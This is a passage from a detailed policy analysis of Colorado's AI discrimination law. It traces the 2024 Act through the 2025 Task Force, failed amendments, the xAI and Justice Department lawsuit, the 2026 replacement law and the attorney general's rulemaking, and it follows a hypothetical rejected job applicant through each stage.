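- **Agreement likely with more time.** A clearer definition of consequential decisions, the lists of exemptions, the documents that developers give deployers, and the timing of impact assessments.
- **Agreement only as part of a wider bargain.** The definitions of algorithmic discrimination and of a substantial modification, the rules on when companies must give information to the attorney general, and the deployer's risk management program.
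- **Firm disagreement.** The meaning of "substantial factor", the duty of care, the small-business exemption, a chance to fix violations, trade secrets, the right to appeal, the attorney general's power to make rules and possibly the start date.

The disputes in the third group depended on each other. For example, companies had to redo an impact assessment after a substantial modification, so they cared a great deal about how the law defined "substantial modification." If the law instead required assessments at fixed intervals, the definition might no longer matter. Some groups might also have accepted fewer reports to the attorney general if consumers kept strong rights to notice and explanation.

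The fourth group covered nearly every issue that mattered to the applicant from Denver: whether the résumé score brought the software under the law, whether the employer had to take reasonable care, whether a small employer could skip most of the compliance work, and whether the applicant could appeal. Seven months after the June letter, the Task Force had no recommendation on appeals.

One of the sharpest arguments in January was over the small-business exemption, which covered only deployers. Some members wanted to extend it to developers, while others replied that this would undermine accountability. One member suggested replacing the exemption with requirements that varied by company size. Members also disagreed about trade secrets. Industry members feared that disclosure would help competitors and foreign adversaries, and they pointed to the recent progress of the Chinese AI company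 DeepSeek. Public-interest members answered that the aim was to check whether companies complied with the law, not to give their secrets to rivals.

The Task Force mainly recommended that the parties keep talking. Rodriguez assured the members that the legislature would eventually amend the Act. The report is a useful outline of the dispute, but it records no votes and does not identify who held which position, so a legislator could not have learned from it what a majority would accept on the duty of care.

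### The Flagship Conference

The Center's two-day conference opened on Sunday, February 2, 2025. The Task Force released its report the next day, according to Privacy Daily's *Colo. AI Task Force Seeks More Time on Thorny Issues* (2025). The conference's theme was "New Federalism", the organizers' term for states making and enforcing technology policy because Congress had done little. Silicon Flatirons' *Examining The New Federalism in Technology Policy* describes the program.

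Weiser presented on the theme early in the afternoon, on a panel with David Don of Comcast, Chris Lewis of Public Knowledge and two others. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton moderated, as he had in September. The organizers planned to cover expertise in state government, how companies cope with differing state laws, and lawsuits against social media companies. They reserved AI for the next panel, which was allotted 70 minutes.

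The questions for that panel were whether states were best placed to regulate AI without a federal law, whether a laissez-faire approach or strong precautions would be wiser, and how competition with China should affect the answer. Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor, moderated. Titone and Ellen Goodman, a law professor at Rutgers, gave presentations. The other panelists were Harry Surden of the Center, Adam Burrows of the venture capital firm Range Ventures, and Richard Whitt, president of the GliaNet Alliance. Of the six, only Titone had sat on the Task Force, and none came from the labor, disability or civil liberties groups represented on it. Kaminski spoke the next morning about people's rights over their own likeness.

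The program lists the speakers and questions but not the answers. For Goodman and Whitt, it gives only their job titles. Titone, Burrows and Surden stated relevant views on other occasions within a few months of the panel.

Titone had done so two days earlier, at the Task Force's last meeting. She argued that the law should consider the size of a company's impact rather than the size of the company. Her example was Pied Piper, the small startup in the television comedy *Silicon Valley*, whose product affects millions of people. The argument is strong for developers, since a vendor with 20 employees could score applicants for hundreds of employers. It also counts against the Act's existing exemption, which depended partly on a deployer's headcount. Although a 30-person firm usually hires few people, a 30-person online lender could turn down thousands of applicants. Titone's test leaves out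 the cost of compliance, the founders' main complaint. The suggestion to set different requirements for companies of different sizes was at least an attempt to address both impact and cost.

Burrows, whose fund invests in Colorado technology companies, had spoken to the Task Force in October. The Sum & Substance reported his warning that he would have to advise companies that build or use AI to move their headquarters out of the state unless lawmakers changed the Act. It is unclear how much moving would have helped them, because the Act applied to anyone doing business in Colorado. A company that moved to Texas and kept its Colorado customers would have had the same duties. Investors may still have avoided the state because of its reputation, and a startup choosing where to hire might not have studied the details. Burrows's warning is better evidence of how investors felt about the Act than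 of what it would have cost companies.

### March and April

Surden gave his views on March 7 at the Center's conference on autonomous AI systems. Most of the day was about self-driving vehicles and AI agents, which take a general goal and work out the steps themselves. In the transcript Silicon Flatirons published, Surden mentions Colorado in passing as one of a couple of states with some AI legislation. Kaminski, who had just spent months on the Colorado law, was due to moderate the panel on law and policy, but she was ill and Surden took her place.

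An audience member asked whether the law could judge AI by what it does, regardless of the technology. Surden thought this "a pretty good idea". He said it often means waiting to see which harms arise, which he tended to think was the best approach. He added that existing law might already cover old harms in new forms. He was not talking about the 2024 Act, and his answer only partly counts against it. Lawmakers had not waited for harm, but they had tied most of the Act's duties to particular uses of AI, as he preferred.

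Surden also said that the European Union had written most of its AI Act when a typical system had one job, so regulators could predict its risks. With a general-purpose model, he said, the risk depends on what the user does with it. Surden did not draw this conclusion, but that is another reason to doubt the June letter's plan to move duties from deployers to developers.

Others on the panel were less willing to wait. David Levine, a law professor at Elon University, said he was not sure he agreed with Surden. He argued that even an imperfect early law shows companies what regulators are worried about, and he called notice to people dealing with AI "low hanging fruit". Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, wanted regulators to enforce existing laws first and then look for gaps, but said that each of those laws reaches only part of the problem and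 that large companies can exhaust an agency by disputing whether a rule covers their product.

On an earlier panel that day, Elana Zeide, a law professor at the University of Nebraska who studies AI in hiring and education, said that people who check a system's decisions often defer to it, and that after enough repetition they approve its output much as everyone accepts terms of service. This tendency is a reason to doubt both the 2024 Act's right of appeal to a human reviewer and Weiser's suggestion that human involvement might sometimes be a sufficient safeguard.

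On April 1, the Center and the law school's Daniels Fund ethics program held a panel on AI and privacy. The listed subjects included "Colorado's current regulatory efforts" and a comparison of European and state regulation. Krishnamurthy moderated. Stevie DeGroff came, as she had in September, from Weiser's office, the only one with power to enforce the Act. The other panelists were Kaminski, Schroeder, a lawyer from the firm Husch Blackwell, and a consultant. The participants included a member of the Task Force that had failed to agree on how to change the Act. Five weeks later, Weiser told a Senate committee that a bill to amend the Act was inadequate as introduced (Weiser, 2025, *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*).

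## From failed amendments to a replacement law, 2025 to 2026

Colorado lawmakers failed to amend the 2024 Act in May 2025, settled for a delay that August, and replaced the Act in May 2026, shortly after a federal court had put enforcement on hold. The 2026 Act keeps most of the rights the 2024 Act gave a rejected job applicant but drops nearly all the requirements that would have made companies look for discrimination.

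### The bill that died in May 2025

Rodriguez introduced Senate Bill 25-318 about nine days before the end of the 2025 session. According to McDermott Will & Emery's *Colorado Fails to Amend Groundbreaking AI Law* (2025), the bill would have removed the duty of reasonable care, a point on which the Task Force had found firm disagreement. KUNC's *Attempt to tweak Colorado’s first-in-the-nation artificial intelligence law is killed* (2025) reported that it would also have delayed the most demanding duties until 2027, set start dates by company size, and exempted companies with fewer than 100 workers rather than fewer than 50. Rodriguez planned a further amendment to move the law's start from February 1 to April 14, 2026.

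No witness supported SB25-318 at its hearing on May 5. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25-318* (2025) lists nine witnesses, of whom five opposed the bill, three wanted amendments and one was neutral. Four of the five opponents represented the Colorado Technology Association.

Its president, Brittany Morris Saunders, said that Colorado was still the only state with such a law and asked for a delay until the end of 2026. Seth Sternberg of Honor called the bill a "last-minute, poorly executed patch". Jenifer Waller of the Colorado Bankers Association raised the most concrete objection. The bill exempted anti-fraud systems unless a bank used them for a consequential decision, but it also widened the definition of a consequential decision to include denying someone a good or service. Waller read this to mean that a bank would have to send a notice whenever it blocked a suspicious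 card payment. If she was right, this was a serious drafting mistake, but an amendment could have fixed it.

Kjersten Forseth, who lobbied for the Colorado AFL-CIO, said, "We gave industry 90% of what they wanted," but that it was not enough because technology companies could not agree among themselves. The figure comes from a lobbyist, but the loss of the duty of care suggests that the concessions were large. Forseth added that workers were already subject to AI and that companies would not tell them when or how.

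Rodriguez asked Saunders whether the bill was at least an improvement. Saunders replied that if the association's board had thought so, it would have asked for amendments instead of opposing the bill. The association was therefore willing to keep a law it disliked, at least for a while, rather than accept a weaker one. It may have expected a better deal closer to the deadline. Rodriguez then moved to kill his own bill, and the committee agreed, 5 to 2.

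Later that day Polis, Weiser, Denver's mayor and three members of Congress asked legislators to delay the Act until January 2027. KUNC reported that the bill's failure seemed to surprise Polis, and that by then the legislature had no time to revive it. The officials wanted time for a framework that would protect privacy and fairness without driving business away. They did not say what it should contain, 11 months after Polis and Weiser had first promised a revision.

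### Weiser's criticism and the August delay

Weiser was blunter on August 5, 2025, at Mountain Connect, a Denver conference that the Center did not run. He called the law "really problematic" and said that a year's effort had failed to fix it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025). He also said that the bill had moved so quickly in 2024 that nobody had brought him in, although he was an expert, and that he first discussed it with the technology community after Polis had signed it. This is hard to reconcile with his office's testimony on the bill that spring, unless he meant only that the sponsors had not consulted him personally.

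Dan Caruso, who founded the network company Zayo, shared the stage. He compared the Act to a state in the late 1990s deciding it was scared of the internet and making it hard to work on there. The comparison is unfair, since most of the Act's duties applied only to high-risk systems. Weiser was not against state regulation of AI, and had led a bipartisan group of attorneys general against a federal moratorium on such regulation.

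Lawmakers returned for a special session that month. The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB25B-008* (2025) records that a Senate committee voted 3 to 2 on August 21 against advancing a bill by Senator Mark Baisley. The bill would have repealed the 2024 Act and affirmed that existing consumer protections apply whatever technology a company uses. Weiser had asked in 2024 whether general laws might be enough, and Baisley's bill would have relied on them in place of the Act.

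The Act's sponsors sought a compromise with SB25B-004, which they called the AI Sunshine Act. Titone described the bill at the Center the following February, in a session transcribed in Silicon Flatirons' *To Have and Have Not* (2026). The bill would have built on existing discrimination and product safety law because, Titone said, the 2024 Act had become "a little bit convoluted" and placed too much of the burden on companies. The compromise collapsed, and lawmakers reduced the bill to a delay of the Act's start date until June 30, 2026. Titone told the audience to read the earlier version because the final one "was just an extension."

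### The Center's conference in February 2026

The Center held its Flagship Conference on February 1 and 2, 2026, on the theme of unequal access to technology. Weiser moderated a conversation with the former telecom executive Larissa Herda and the investor Seth Levine about whether AI was a financial bubble. He asked what today's regulators should learn from the telecom frauds of a generation ago. The conversation covered investment and accounting, not the 2024 Act.

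The Act came up on the next panel, "Using AI Tools in Significant Decisions", which Kaminski moderated. She divided the legal tools into two groups, both of which the 2024 Act had used. The first gives individuals rights, such as notice, access to data, correction and appeal. The second is meant to make the system itself work, through impact assessments, testing and quality checks.

Titone said that the sponsors' next bill would have four aims: disclosure, transparency about the data behind a decision, a consumer's right to correct that data, and liability, which mattered most to her. If a deployer faced a discrimination suit over what the software did, she said, the developer "gets off scot-free", and without liability nothing would stop developers from releasing unproven systems. She called what she wanted "joint and several liability", but that term means a victim can collect the whole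 sum from either company. She wanted courts to decide which company was more at fault, which is closer to what lawmakers passed in May.

Philip Gordon, a lawyer at Littler Mendelson who advises employers, also wanted liability settled by statute or regulation. He said his clients did not want to discriminate but found it very hard to test hiring software for bias. When they asked vendors to do the assessment, the vendors refused, saying the laws didn't really apply because their tools only assisted human decision-makers. Many of his clients that operated in several places had stopped using AI tools where special rules applied. That is a drawback of regulation, although the evidence is one lawyer's account of his own clients. Gordon also thought the Colorado law would probably change before June 30.

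Other panelists doubted that individual rights alone would achieve much. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) said rights to information and correction give people "homework" about technology they never asked for. Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, said clinicians are bad at noticing AI's mistakes and get worse as their own skills fade. He saw a lot of benefit in addressing bias proactively instead of relying on existing legal theories.

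Stevie DeGroff of Weiser's office, speaking only for herself, described a lighter way to encourage testing. Colorado's privacy rules do not require a company that profiles consumers to test its system for bias, but the company must disclose whether and how it has done so. Those rules mostly exclude employment, though, so they would not have helped the applicant from Denver.

The published program of the Center's AI conference in March covered uses of AI and data centers, and listed no session on the law.

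### The lawsuit and the suspension of enforcement

While a working group that Polis had convened looked for a replacement, Elon Musk's company xAI sued Weiser in federal court on April 9, 2026, to block the 2024 Act. The company argued that the Act violated several parts of the US Constitution, according to HR Dive (2026). On April 24 the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, the first time the federal government had directly joined a lawsuit against a state AI law, as PPC Land (2026) reported.

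The Justice Department argued that the Act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it both compelled developers to discriminate on protected characteristics and let them discriminate to promote diversity (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026, *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*). In its announcement, the department objected to a "carveout" for algorithms meant to increase diversity or redress past discrimination (Justice Department, 2026).

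The diversity argument looks weak for hiring. The Act's definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded uses meant to increase diversity, but the Act did not suspend any other law, so an employer that preferred applicants by race would still have faced suits under older statutes. The compulsion claim is more serious, because a vendor worried about unequal pass rates might have adjusted scores by race to be safe. But the Act covered only unlawful effects, and the vendor could also have complied by removing a criterion unrelated to the job.

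By April 28, before the court had ruled on these questions, a magistrate judge had granted a joint motion to stay enforcement. xAI was to ask for an injunction or amend its complaint within 28 days of Colorado adopting either rules under the Act or a new law.

### The rejected applicant under the 2026 Act

Lawmakers introduced the replacement bill, Senate Bill 26-189, on May 1. The Senate passed it on May 7, the House passed it on May 9, and Polis signed it on May 14, according to FastDemocracy's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). Weiser had criticized the 2024 Act for arriving late in the session. Its replacement spent even less time in the legislature, but it followed two years of argument. Rodriguez was again a lead sponsor, and CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* described broad bipartisan support. The co-sponsors included Titone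 and Baisley, who had wanted no AI-specific law nine months earlier. The new start date of January 1, 2027 gave the signers of the May 2025 letter the delay they had requested.

The table applies both laws to the employer that interviews only people whose résumés score at least 70, and to the applicant it rejected, who scored 58. The second column follows the text of the new law that the Colorado General Assembly passed.

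| | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| General duty | Reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | None beyond existing law |
| Vendor's file for the employer | Uses, data, limitations, testing and safeguards | Uses, categories of data, known limitations, instructions for use and human review |
| Employer's own checks | Risk program, impact assessments, annual review | None, but compliance records for three years |
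| Before the decision | Notice describing the system and its purpose | Notice that the employer uses such a system and how to learn more |
| After the rejection | Principal reasons, with no deadline | The decision and the software's role, within 30 days |
| Wrong data | Right to correct it | Right to correct it, but not a score or prediction |
| Second look | Appeal, with human review if technically feasible | Human review, if commercially reasonable |
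| Discrimination discovered | Report to the attorney general within 90 days | No report |
| Enforcement | Attorney general, with a defense for companies that fix their own violations | Attorney general, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The résumé software still falls under the law. The new test is whether its output "materially influences" the decision, meaning it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring people. This is somewhat narrower than the 2024 test, which required only that the score could have changed the result. A recruiter who reads every résumé before glancing at the score now has a better argument that the software made no difference.

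The 2024 Act protected only Colorado residents. The new law's definition of a consumer also includes anyone a company evaluates for an opportunity in Colorado, so a Wyoming resident who applies for a job in Denver is probably covered. The new law also removes the small-business exemption and most of the duties from which it exempted small businesses.

The replacement law improves human review on paper by setting a standard for the reviewer, which the 2024 Act did not. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to override the decision, consider the relevant primary evidence (here, the résumé) and not default to the software's output. A reviewer who followed these rules would probably notice if the software had misread the applicant's experience. But Price's point about clinicians applies to recruiters as well, and telling them not to defer to a machine may not change much. Employers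 can also refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable. Gordon had told the Center's audience that companies receiving tens of thousands of applications could not review them all, and such a company could make the same argument about reviewing every rejection on request.

The applicant gains most from the new rules on liability. Lawmakers confirmed that people can sue both developers and deployers under Colorado's discrimination laws, with fault divided according to each company's share. The vendor is liable only if the employer used the software as the vendor intended or marketed it. Neither company can use a contract to shift liability for its own discrimination to the other, and Holland & Knight (2026) advised companies to review their contracts with AI vendors immediately. The liability rules largely resolve Titone's complaint about developers, and they give the vendor a reason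 to test for bias even if the attorney general takes no action.

The replacement law does much less to help an applicant prove a case. The applicant from Denver will learn that software scored the résumé, but no company has to compare pass rates by age or keep the results. A vendor has to disclose only the limitations it knows about, so a vendor that never tests has less to disclose. Lawmakers kept one of Kaminski's two groups of tools, the individual rights, and dropped most of the other.

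The law also exempts more of health care. Most of its duties do not apply to providers and insurers covered by the federal health privacy law, except when they make employment decisions. The algorithm in Kaminski's example, which underrated the needs of Black patients, would therefore be mostly exempt, though the provider would still have to give patients a general notice that it uses advanced technologies.

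### Weiser's rules

Lawmakers left important details to Weiser, who had to adopt rules on the disclosures and consumer rights by January 1, 2027. His office took informal comments until July 13, proposed rules on August 11 and scheduled a hearing for October 26, according to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*. The rules also cover a separate 2026 law on chatbots.

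The August draft restored some of what the new law had left out. The law did not require employers to give the principal reasons for a rejection. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) would require them to do so, and a vague reference to internal standards would not be enough. If a score, such as the applicant's 58, was a principal reason, the employer would have to disclose it and identify the personal data behind it. Byte Back (2026) noted that the draft also extended duties to "midstream developers". For example, a vendor that built its résumé tool on another company's covered software would have to obtain that company's documentation and pass it on.

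Weiser's office revised the draft on October 6, but the U.S. Chamber of Commerce thought it still went too far. Writing for the Chamber in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected mainly that the state would presume the applicant's score had materially influenced the decision if the recruiter saw the score and the rejection was consistent with it. Crenshaw argued that this confuses correlation with causation, because a careful recruiter might reach the same conclusion independently. That is true, but the employer is the one who knows how the recruiter decided, and it could rebut the presumption with evidence of an independent review. It could also rebut it by showing that it consistently applied a "hard cut-off", which presumably means a fixed requirement such as a professional license. If the term included a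 cut-off on the software's own score, the employer in the example could escape the law by applying its 70-point rule strictly.

The Chamber also opposed giving people their scores because it feared this would help them work out how a model operates. It objected to naming every source of personal data instead of listing categories, and wanted at least 12 months to comply after the final rules. Weiser's office had offered only to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw replied that this does not bind later decisions, and complained that the office had published no quantitative analysis of the rules' cost. The complaint is awkward for Weiser because he had argued at the Center in 2024 that disclosure should not cost consumers more than they gain from it.

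At the October hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries pressed for more time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. EPIC also testified and joined the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay in asking for stronger rules.

Davis Polk (2026) described the January start as conditional on Weiser finishing the rules, but lawmakers set the date without that condition. On November 20, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave January 1, 2027, as the start. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on October 8 that the lawsuit was continuing and enforcement was suspended. However, the April stay concerned the 2024 Act, so it is unclear whether it would protect a company that ignored the new one. xAI would also need different arguments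 against the 2026 Act, which omits both the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the diversity exception that the Justice Department had attacked.
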